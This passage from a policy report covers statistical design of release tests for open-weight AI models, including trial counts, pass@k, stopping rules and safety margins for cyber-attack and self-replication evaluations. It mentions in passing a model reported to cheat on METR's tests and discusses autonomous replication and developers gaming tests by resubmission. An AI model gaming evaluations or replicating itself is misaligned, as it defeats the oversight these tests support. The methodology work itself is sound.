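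Faulty checking software has a similar effect. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a set of web-browser tasks in which broken checks led testers to underestimate performance by 28%.

Counting refusals as failures can lower a score even more. In tests by Air and colleagues, GPT-5.4 produced a working copy in 12 of the 36 runs in which it didn't refuse, or 33%. Including its 46 refusals would have cut that to 15%. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the rate would have fallen from 19% to 7%. Refusal rates also vary widely between targets. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time against the first target, never against the second and 78% of the time against the third. A tester should never score a refusal as inability. Leaving refusals out of the calculation is better, and repeating the runs with a version of the model that doesn't refuse is better still.

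A release test also needs a rule for unclear runs. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday computer tasks, requires a run to meet every criterion and counts it as not passing if the grader finds any criterion ambiguous. That rule is strict when applied to a product, but in a release test it favours publication because it makes the model look less capable of harm, so unclear runs should go to a human reviewer.

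### Saturation and human baselines

A test becomes saturated when the best models score near its maximum. The leading score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in later tests Mythos Preview completed two test networks, The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. AISI expects that test networks without defenders will soon stop distinguishing between the strongest models.

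A low score on a saturated test is still reassuring. But once nearly every new model exceeds the cut-off, either the rule blocks them all or officials routinely waive it. The regulator then needs a harder test, and should run both tests on the same models for a while to find which score on the new test corresponds to the old cut-off.

Human baselines help with that by giving a score meaning outside the test. Experts score 48% on AISI's chemistry questions, for example, so a model that scores 50% does about as well as experts on them. METR's time horizons also compare models with people, using the time people take to complete tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. An estimate of 270 hours is therefore unreliable, because METR has no tasks close to that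 length.

The usefulness of a human baseline depends on which people are tested. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares Claude Code with human participants who had earlier attempted the same hacking challenges. Even with AI assistance, the participants generally struggled, and they almost never solved the harder challenges. Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each one in under an hour. For a law about misuse, this comparison is more useful than one with experts because it shows what a user without hacking skills could now do. Self-replication has no direct human equivalent, but testers could still set a baseline by timing system administrators as they install the same model on the same machines.

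### What a written criterion must state

- The end state that counts as success, in terms an outsider could check.
- What the agent has at the start, including machines, accounts, money, login details and hints.
- What help people may give during a run, and how they record it.
- Which services are real, which are simulated, and how the simulated ones differ from reality.
- How long the end state must last. For replication, also whether the copy must survive a restart, cover its costs and make a copy of its own.
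- Whether milestones count towards the threshold or only lead to more testing.
- Who or what grades the runs, how often that grader is wrong, and who decides unclear cases.
- Which shortcuts are forbidden, and what happens to a run that uses one.
- How refusals enter the calculation.
- Evidence that the task works: a reference solution passes, and an agent that does nothing fails.
- The human baseline, with the participants' skill, tools and time.
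- The level of scores at which the regulator must replace the test.

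## Choosing the number of trials and the decision rule

With a written criterion, a tester can label each run a success or a failure, but must still decide how many runs to make and how many successes a model may have and still pass. Chance affects every run because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so an agent may attack the same server differently from one run to the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for analysing test results, scores from two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

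### How much a row of failures proves

Suppose a model's true success rate on a task is *p*, the share of runs it would complete if testing went on forever. The chance that it fails *n* independent runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who has seen *n* failures can ask how high *p* would have to be for such a row to be only 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

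upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Runs, all failures | Upper bound on the true success rate | Cost at $46 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $460 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $1,380 |
| 59 | just under 5% | $2,714 |
| 299 | just under 1% | $13,754 |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | $137,770 |

The price is AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 on The Last Ones. Even if all ten of AISI's usual runs fail, the result is still compatible with a model that succeeds one time in four. For larger numbers of runs with no successes, the highest compatible success rate is close to 3 divided by *n*, the number of runs.

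In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) borrow from aviation certification and propose basing AI regulation on an auditable upper bound on a system's true failure rate. A release test would instead bound the model's success rate on dangerous tasks, but the arithmetic is the same.

When some runs succeed, the tester can calculate a range instead. Two successes in ten runs give a two-sided 95% interval of roughly 3% to 56% for the success rate. AISI's results for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones show how little ten runs can establish. The older version completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and the newer version in six. The newer version may well be better, but if two equally capable models had nine successes between them in ten runs each, the split would be at least this uneven about 37% of the time.

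These bounds account only for chance failures. If the scaffold is broken, the model will fail whether testers run it ten times or 299. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a positive control, in which testers run the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. If the procedure finds the capability in that model only half the time, a failure by the new model is much weaker evidence that it lacks the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report the result.

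### Two errors and the burden of proof

A rule can go wrong by clearing a dangerous model or by blocking a harmless one. Suppose a regulator considers a true success rate of 5% dangerous and requires 59 runs without a success. A model at exactly 5% passes about one time in 20, but the rule also blocks a model with a true rate of 2%, well under the limit, about 70% of the time.

The regulator can block fewer of them without clearing more dangerous ones by paying for more runs and allowing a few successes. Each plan in this table gives a model with a 5% rate no more than a 5% chance of passing:

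| Runs | Successes allowed | Chance that a model with a 2% rate passes | Cost at $46 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | $2,714 |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | $4,278 |
| 181 | 4 | 70% | $8,326 |
| 311 | 9 | 90% | $14,306 |

Spending about $11,600 more on runs triples the harmless model's chance of passing. Because this benefits the developer, a law could require at least 59 runs and let developers pay for a longer plan, provided they choose it before testing starts. A model far below the limit needs fewer runs than one just below it. Accurate grading also reduces the number of runs needed, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) shows for AI graders that make mistakes.

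With a small test, the outcome can depend entirely on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is again 5% and the tester makes ten runs. If the regulator has to show that the success rate is above 5%, it needs at least three successes. For a model with a true success rate of 20%, the regulator would fail to show this 68% of the time. If the developer has to show that the rate is below 5%, even ten failures are not enough. With zero, one or two successes, the model can therefore be published if the regulator has the burden of proof, but not if the developer does.

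Nobody can recall published weights, so there is a good case for placing the burden of proof on the developer. That case weakens if the regulator refuses to pay for or permit enough runs to meet the burden. Requiring a developer to prove a rate below 5% with a ten-run test effectively bans release, because ten runs are too few to prove it even if the model fails every one.

Kaur proposes a way to set how strong the evidence must be. The regulator states how many times worse it is to clear a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one, and the odds it assigned before the test to the model being dangerous. Multiplying the two numbers gives the factor by which a clean result must reduce those odds. If a wrong clearance is 100 times worse than a wrong delay and the odds are even, the factor is 100. Distinguishing a model with a 1% rate from one with a 0.5% rate to that standard takes 915 clean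 runs. If the regulator's initial odds are instead nine to one that the model is harmless, it takes 478 clean runs.

The weak point of this method is that it needs starting odds that the model is dangerous. Tests don't provide these odds, and a developer and a regulator will disagree about them. But a regulator who simply picks 95% confidence is also deciding how to weigh releasing a dangerous model against withholding a safe one, and that decision is harder to see.

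### When one success is enough

RepliBench's measure, pass@k, suits an attacker who can keep trying, because it is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. For a single task with a constant success rate *p*:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model with a 1% success rate has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. In autonomous replication, that one success may leave a working copy that can make further attempts.

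Companies that buy agents usually want the opposite measure, the probability that *all* of *k* attempts succeed. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) present both measures alongside the single-attempt success rate in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time completes ten attempts in a row only about 35% of the time. That would be a serious fault in a customer-service product, but it is not reassuring about a worm, which may need to succeed only once. A release rule that used this commercial reliability measure would make dangerous models look safe.

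Testers can also underestimate pass@k by calculating it carelessly. It seems natural to put the observed success rate into the formula above, but *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that this gives a biased estimate. The bias is downwards, which favours publication. The standard correction uses the number of runs *n* and the number of successes *c*:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

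C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one success in ten runs and *k* = 5, the corrected estimate is 50%, while the simple formula gives 41%.

A test with no successes gives much weaker assurance when the tester cares about many attempts rather than one. After *n* failures on a task, the upper bound on pass@k is 1 − 0.05^(*k*/*n*). The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could still be as high as 99% after 59 failures, and 63% after 299. Getting that bound below 5% takes 5,841 runs without a success. At GLM-5.2's price, those runs would cost about $269,000, which is expensive for a test but small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

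Averaging over many tasks also hides how much extra attempts would help. Suppose a model attempts each task once and succeeds on 10% of them. If it has a 10% chance on every task, it would solve practically all of them within 100 attempts at each. If it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, extra attempts would add nothing. A test with one attempt per task can't distinguish these cases, however many tasks it contains.

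Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove more generally that results from *n* attempts per task determine average pass@k only up to *k* = *n*, apart from special cases. They then used a public set of mathematics and programming problems on which models had made 10,000 attempts each. From 16 attempts per problem, they estimated the range of possible values for the share of problems that would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The highest and lowest values consistent with the data differed by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst.

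Researchers have developed ways to forecast pass@k from fewer than k attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses between one and 100 attempts per problem to predict results for up to 1,000. Singh and Singh accept that such forecasts can be useful but point out that they depend on an assumed pattern of difficulty across tasks. In one of their cases, a common assumption understated the share of unsolved problems by a factor of at least 85. Forecasts are a reasonable way to choose which models to test further, but if a law sets a limit on pass@1000, testers should make about 1,000 attempts on at least some of the tasks.

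### Choosing k

*k* should be based on the number of attempts that the attacker described in the rule can afford. An attempt at The Last Ones costs $46, so $5,000 buys 108. Replication with a small model is far cheaper. Air and colleagues give figures of 30 to 60 minutes per replication and $1–2 an hour for hardware, or $0.50 to $2 per attempt, so $1,000 buys between 500 and 2,000 attempts. Over 1,000 attempts, a success rate of only 0.07% gives an even chance of at least one success.

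For replication, a drafter could instead count the attempts a copy can make before somebody removes it. A copy could make 240 to 480 attempts in ten days, the median time Air and colleagues cite for companies to detect an intrusion. At 240 attempts, a success rate of about 0.4% produces one new copy on average. Ruling out a rate that high takes around 720 runs without a success. This calculation is strict because it assumes that the copy never runs out of suitable targets, so a regulator with good data on vulnerable machines could justify a smaller *k*.

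A large *k* makes less sense when failed attempts have consequences. An intruder who would need more than 20 tries to break into a well-guarded company may set off an alarm on the third. In biology, someone with 100 sets of laboratory instructions can't tell which one works without trying them, so *k* should be closer to the number of experiments that person could run.

### Repeating tasks and adding new ones

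The formulas above assume that each run is independent of the others. Runs of the same task usually aren't, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason. The usual correction divides the number of runs by the "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between runs of the same task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 20 tasks, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the 200 runs are equivalent to about 54 independent ones. If all 200 fail, the upper bound is about 5.4%, compared with 1.5% for 200 independent runs. Kaur warns that using the reduced number is only an approximation and prefers a statistical model that gives each task its own success rate.

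The same 200 runs spread over 100 tasks, with two runs each, would be equivalent to about 154 independent runs. At this correlation, the original 20 tasks would be equivalent to at most 67 independent runs, however many times they were repeated. A tester who sees only failures can't estimate the correlation from them and would have to take it from earlier models' results on the same tasks.

Large corrections are common. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analysed a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, so the test was about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

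What counts as one trial also matters. Kaur describes an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each building on the response to the last. That is one trial, and an independent replication would start again with a different expert or a new random seed. Likewise, an agent that tries 20 passwords during a single attack has completed one trial.

Running more attempts at each task serves a different purpose from adding more tasks. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a February 2026 report by CAISI and another part of the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" from "generalized accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

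Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for the uncertainty in generalized accuracy. With *M* tasks and *N* attempts at each:

variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ *N*) ÷ *M*

Extra attempts at each task shrink only the part divided by *N*. Suppose, as in an example of Miller's, that the model's success rates across tasks are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Ten attempts at each of 20 tasks then give a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and unlimited attempts at those tasks would reduce it only to 6.5. Spreading the same 200 attempts over 200 tasks gives a standard error of 3.5 points.

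Replication tests tend to have few tasks, since building a realistic target takes work. A tester who ran an agent 299 times against a single server would learn a lot about how it performs on that server but little about how it would perform on others. To rule out a capability in general, the tester should add different servers before repeating runs on the same ones.

A low average can also hide a high success rate on one task. A model that always breaks into one server out of 20 and never into the other 19 has an average success rate of 5%, but someone who knows this will look for machines like the one it can break into. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, suggests using worst-case statistics to assess risk (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). A release rule could therefore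 set one limit for the average and another for the task on which the model does best. Testers would need to run every task enough times to support the second limit, then do a new set of runs on the highest-scoring task to check that its score wasn't luck.

### When testing may stop

The 59-run test works only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. If the tester could instead continue until the model failed 59 times in a row, every model that sometimes fails would eventually pass. A model with a 5% success rate would take about 392 runs on average, costing $18,000. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Model Evaluation with Selective Queries*, state that a test designed for a fixed number of observations generally loses its error guarantee if the results influence when it ends.

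Stopping early is still useful because some models clearly pass or fail after a few runs. "Anytime-valid" methods allow this by updating a score after each run. Kuang and Xia use such scores to find the best models in a group, but they can also be used to test a model against a cut-off. For a 5% limit, a tester could start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.99/0.95 (about 1.04) after each failure and by 0.2 after each success, and clear the model if the score ever reached 20.

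For a model with a true rate of exactly 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter when the tester decides to stop. A model that never succeeds passes after 73 runs instead of 59. For each success, a model needs about 39 more failures to pass. A model with a 2% rate passes after about 365 runs on average, but one with a 4% rate usually never passes, so the rule also needs a maximum number of runs.

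The choice of method greatly affects how many trials are needed. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes another valid stopping rule, which ends the test when a confidence band lies entirely on one side of the limit. The band is wide when successes are rare, so at a 5% limit and 95% confidence, a model would need about 1,220 failures without a success to pass.

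Developers can also evade a sound test by taking it repeatedly. A model with a 5% success rate has about an even chance of passing the 59-run test at least once in 14 tries. The developer can submit different weights each time, since a training run produces many slightly different versions. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that classical hypothesis tests do not account for the developer's incentives.

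Banning resubmission would prevent a developer that had really removed a dangerous capability from showing it. A rule could instead require more clean runs at each submission. If the permitted chance of a wrong clearance starts at 2.5% and halves each time, the first submission needs 72 clean runs, the second 86 and the third 99. The total chance of clearing a model with a 5% success rate on the dangerous task then stays below 5%, however often the developer resubmits. This works only if developers report every test they run on a model and its close variants, including private tests that use the official tasks.

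Pre-registration, which means fixing the plan before seeing any results, covers the remaining choices. Kaur would include in the plan the harm categories, the success rates the test must be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria. NAAIMES goes further and has evaluators draft and approve their report before they set up the model. For a release test, the plan should also say what happens to crashed runs. If the tester may discard them after looking at the transcripts, a model that succeeded once could still pass under a rule that allows no successes.

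Setting tasks aside for tuning the scaffold makes the final test smaller. NAAIMES suggests, as a rule of thumb, using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and the rest for the final test. If testers divided RepliBench's 86 tasks this way, they would have only 17 to 26 left for deciding whether a model could be published.

### What guidance asks for and what evaluators do

Official guidance has improved in 2026 but does not specify the main numbers. NAAIMES tells evaluators to run several trials of each item, use a power analysis to choose the number of items and report the uncertainty. A power analysis calculates how large a test must be to detect a difference of a given size. The guidance sets no minimum number of trials and says evaluators should weigh that number against their budget. It also leaves tests of agents largely to other documents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark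 Evaluations* introduces a voluntary draft guide to running and reporting benchmark tests. The agency took comments on the draft until the end of March 2026.

For analyzing results, the NIST report on statistical models recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. In a test on 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method often gave narrower intervals than simple averages, though it requires more assumptions. A regulator could use it to compare AI models, but a pass-or-fail rule that a developer may challenge in court is easier to defend if anyone can check it with simple arithmetic.

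Published evaluations vary widely in size. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a study of business software agents, ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested open-weight models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, on 1,148 simulated networks, with one run per network for each model and set of conditions. The networks reuse 287 attack routes in four settings each, so the runs are not all independent.

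Longer and more realistic tests have far fewer runs. The replication studies mostly ran each model between ten and about 50 times. On The Last Ones, AISI ran some models 15 times with 10 million tokens but only five times with the full 100 million. If a model failed all five runs, the upper bound on its success rate would be 45%, far too high to clear it for release.

Written safety tests do better on sample size. Kaur examined eight widely used sets of prompts and found that seven contained at least 299, enough to rule out a 1% rate of harmful answers if the prompts were independent. None had the 2,995 needed to rule out 0.1%. Reporting is weaker. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on frontier models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro gives a 95% interval for each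 model's overall score, but only plain percentages for individual benchmarks. If a threshold used one of those benchmarks, a developer just above the cut-off would have good reason to ask how many runs produced the figure.

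## Setting the level and the safety margin

Enough trials will show how often a model succeeds, but someone still has to decide what success rate is too high. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out in July 2026, four days before the model's Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. It reports that on The Last Ones, a 32-step test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed every step in one of ten attempts.

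Whether that was acceptable depends on the standard used. A rule with an *absolute* level might forbid releasing any model that can complete the attack, which would have blocked Kimi K3. Under a rule on *marginal risk*, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible, the decision would have depended on how far Kimi K3 went beyond GLM-5.2, which averaged 11 steps. A rule that only required a *lag* behind the best closed models would probably have allowed the release, because those models averaged 28.5 steps.

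### An absolute level

With an absolute level, the regulator names a capability that no published model may have and keeps the level fixed whatever other developers release. Developers know the limit before they start training, and they can't raise it by publishing models slightly better than one another's. The level can also describe a concrete ability. For example, UK AISI and CAISI took Kimi K3's one complete run as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone gives it a way in.

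A fixed level stops working when someone beyond the law's reach publishes a model above it. Anyone has been able to download Kimi K3 since 27 July 2026. A country that continued to ban models able to complete The Last Ones would deny new models to its own hospitals and security teams while criminals used Kimi K3.

### Marginal risk and the ratchet

Blocking a model does little good if people can already get an equivalent, and it still has all the usual downsides. In June, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) applied this reasoning to Anthropic's closed Mythos model. That was premature, because CAISI judged GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, to be significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. The argument is stronger now that AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)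 has reported that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security.

Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. A model that exceeds the closed frontier gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below it gets a simplified evaluation.

How much an open-weight model adds depends heavily on the baseline. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, which the public can't do. A regulator who used those scores as the baseline would conclude that Kimi K3 added nothing, although no earlier open-weight model that the two bodies tested was as good at hacking. The baseline should be what a criminal can use, which means other open-weight models and hosted models with their safeguards on.

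Even with the right baseline, a marginal rule can permit more capability with each release. Suppose a regulator lets each release go six steps further on The Last Ones than the best open-weight model available at the time. Kimi K3 passes, because it averages 17 steps against GLM-5.2's 11. A model averaging 23 steps can pass next, and then one averaging 29, which is more than the best closed models managed in July. Each release seems to add little risk over the last, but after three, anyone can download a model that completes nearly the whole attack.

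Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases compound, and they advise developers to review periodically whether the trend has changed where the threshold should be. But if several companies release models in turn, no single company has much reason to add up the increases.

A regulator could limit the total increase across releases by freezing the baseline. If it allowed ten steps in total above GLM-5.2 until the next review, Kimi K3 would use six and leave four for everyone else. If foreign releases count, one Chinese model can use up the allowance of developers who have published nothing, but if they don't, total risk keeps rising through models the regulator doesn't control. A national law can't solve this, but it should at least state which releases count.

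### A fixed lag behind closed models

A lag rule would let developers release an open-weight model with a given capability only after closed models have had that capability for a set time. Defenders could use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers got an equivalent model whose use no one monitors. The threshold would rise automatically as closed models improved, and nobody would have to agree on which score is dangerous.

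In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. The seven-month figure comes from GLM-5.2's result on The Last Ones. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks. AISI's internal tests had shown a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, and its December update on Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests the narrower gap has broadly held.

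Other measures produce different estimates. Epoch AI's general capability index combines many benchmarks, and *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
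| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro's overall score | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo's overall score | 177 days |

A rule requiring a six-month lag would therefore clear or block many models depending on which benchmark the drafter chose. A four-month rule for cyber capabilities would change little, since leading open-weight models already trail by about that much. A twelve-month rule would block nearly all of them.

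More seriously, a lag is not tied to how dangerous a model is. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two GPT-6 models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Under a six-month lag rule, a developer could publish a model with the same ability six months after GPT-6 Astra, whether or not defenders had repaired anything.

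The three bases work better together. An absolute level can determine which models need a formal decision. A comparison with a frozen baseline can then clear a model that adds almost nothing beyond that baseline, and lag estimates can help show how long a delay is likely to be useful.

### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 asks developers to judge four things together:

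- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what rules and oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including malicious users, mistakes and the model's own faults.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model makes possible, including after a well-resourced group has retrained it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance through better network security or checks on DNA orders.

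The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much a society can absorb. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one country but not in another, or become acceptable after defences improve.

Tse and colleagues argue that the capability cut-off should be lower for open weights than for hosted models. A hosted provider can reduce some risk by watching for misuse and closing accounts, but publication makes a model available to every kind of user at once. They concede that the contrast is less clear-cut in practice, since customers can sometimes use a provider's own fine-tuning service to override safeguards. They also think cut-offs might rise over time if the open-weight community gets good at finding threats. They don't say how much lower the cut-off should start.

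The framework then places each model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after malicious retraining | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring of feedback |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with mitigations | Release in stages, or restrict access to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone release and evaluate again |

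Open-weight models differ most from hosted ones in the yellow zone. Identity checks and filters work only while a model is hosted, so a yellow result for an open-weight model has to mean delaying the release or limiting who gets the weights.

### What company wording commits a developer to

A tester could check little of this wording directly. The framework's rule for the red zone is "Release is suspended or postponed whenever a model crosses domain-specific red lines". That is testable only when each red line has a task and a score attached, but Tse and colleagues define red lines as unacceptable outcomes. Their general rule is that a threshold is crossed when the first three dimensions "together outpace what R can absorb", where R is resilience, and deciding when that has happened is a matter of judgement. Their analysis also leaves out loss of control.

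The large American companies offer no better example of a replication threshold. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) says that under Anthropic's policy, crossing a defined capability threshold triggers stronger evaluations, safeguards and security. But replication is no longer one of those capabilities, and OpenAI doesn't hold up releases over it either. The old ARC Evals proposal, a success rate below 50% on a named set of replication tasks, is still much closer to something a tester could check.

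### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai had tried a staged release three months before the framework appeared. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it gave access only to selected security partners working in controlled environments, according to Axios. Broader hosted access followed, and Z.ai published the weights last, after finishing its safety evaluations.

The company had reason to hesitate. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4% and Kimi K3 32.2%. On another test, with a six-hour limit per task, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 39. The 22-point lead over Kimi K3 on ExploitBench would have triggered a marginal rule but might not have triggered a lag rule, because the closed model Claude Fable 5 scored 78%.

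Z.ai also tried to help defenders by offering to scan open-source projects for flaws. It said its models had found more than 2,400, over 1,000 of them serious.

Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, later showed that outsiders could use GLM-5.3's weights to build attacks on the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A two-week delay can't protect against this, because every new fix creates the same opportunity. Browser developers would have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

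### Whom withholding delays

Commey's 2026 paper offers a way to think about delays like Z.ai's. It uses a *welfare model*, which adds up the benefits and harms of a decision for society as a whole, to compare four policies: keeping a model hosted, giving selected defenders early access before publication, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with minimal restrictions.

The model separates well-resourced attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. If a developer withholds a model, each group may still find a substitute by stealing the weights, using a foreign release or training something similar. The speed at which a group does this is its substitution rate, λ. If the model has usefulness *q* to the group, publishing it adds this much expected capability by time *t*:

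added capability = *q* × e^(−λ*t*)

In Commey's illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for the model (λ = 0.95 per year), and defenders need about 1.43 years (λ = 0.70). After one year, publication therefore adds 39% of the model's usefulness for these attackers and 50% for defenders, so withholding the model would hold defenders back more than these attackers. But opportunistic attackers have few substitutes, so publication gives them nearly all of the model's usefulness.

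Commey ranks the policies by adding up benefits minus harms over time, giving later years less weight, and subtracting a one-off penalty for irreversible losses. Harm depends on the gap between attackers' and defenders' capability and on the amount of opportunistic misuse. Publication can become better than control if well-resourced attackers find substitutes fast enough, but when opportunistic misuse is severe, control can remain better however fast they find them.

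Each of the four policies was best under some of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions: publishing with safeguards in 43.6% of them, early access for defenders in 31.3%, hosted access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions. Hosted access was best in only 7.7% of combinations when Commey narrowed that range and in 32.3% when Commey widened it.

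The formula for early access is more directly useful. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, λ the attackers' substitution rate and τ the length of the head start. The chance that a defender finishes before attackers get a substitute and before publication is:

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

In Commey's baseline, the repair rate μ is 2.5 per year, so defenders take nearly five months on average to repair their systems. A two-week head start, like the delay Z.ai announced, then has only a 9% chance of working, while a six-month head start has about a 60% chance. If defenders needed only two weeks on average, the two-week head start would work about 62% of the time. Before setting the length of a delay, a regulator should therefore ask how quickly the chosen defenders can repair their systems.

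Under the model, two equally capable AI models can also warrant different decisions, and Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerator chips, which most opportunistic criminals don't have. Many more of them could use a model with the same score that ran on one chip. The release date matters too, because the second of two equally capable models adds less risk than the first.

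Nobody has measured the main inputs to this decision model, including how fast attackers find substitutes and how many people would misuse an AI model only if it were public. A regulator can use the decision model to choose what evidence to request, but not yet to set a cut-off. Giving officials wide discretion to weigh these factors would also make decisions hard to predict. It would be safer to let a test score trigger the decision and allow a few exceptions backed by stated evidence, such as proof that an equivalent AI model is already public.

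### Sizing the margin

Suppose a regulator decides that a model becomes dangerous when people can make it succeed on 70% of a set of tasks. The cut-off for release has to be lower than 70%, because the test score will usually understate what people can eventually do with the weights. The safety margin between the cut-off and 70% has to cover *elicitation shortfall* (what the testers failed to get out of the model), *later gains* (what better scaffolds and further training will add after release) and *test error* (the effect of chance on the score).

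The shortfall and the later gains push in the same direction, so their expected sizes add up. The uncertainties partly cancel, because it is unlikely that every estimate is far too low at once. If they are independent, the regulator can square them, add the squares and take the square root. In this invented example, the figures are percentage points:

| Part of the margin | Expected size | Uncertainty (standard error) |
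|---|---|---|
| Elicitation shortfall | 8 | 4 |
| Later gains | 12 | 6 |
| Test error | 0 | 4 |

The expected sizes add up to 20 points. The combined uncertainty is √(16 + 36 + 16), or about 8.2 points, which is multiplied by 1.645 for one-sided 95% protection, giving 13.6 points. Adding this to the 20 points gives a margin of about 34 points and a cut-off of about 36%.

The same calculation quantifies Tse and colleagues' case for a lower cut-off. The provider of a hosted model can retest it as methods improve and withdraw it if necessary, so a regulator could leave later gains out of the calculation. The cut-off for a hosted model would then be about 53%.

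Once a test is reasonably large, adding trials does little to reduce the margin. Removing test error completely would raise the open-weight cut-off only from 36% to 38%, because most of the margin comes from the other two parts. A developer who wants a smaller margin should therefore put more effort into elicitation. Test error does matter when there are very few trials. For example, Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts at The Last Ones is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%.

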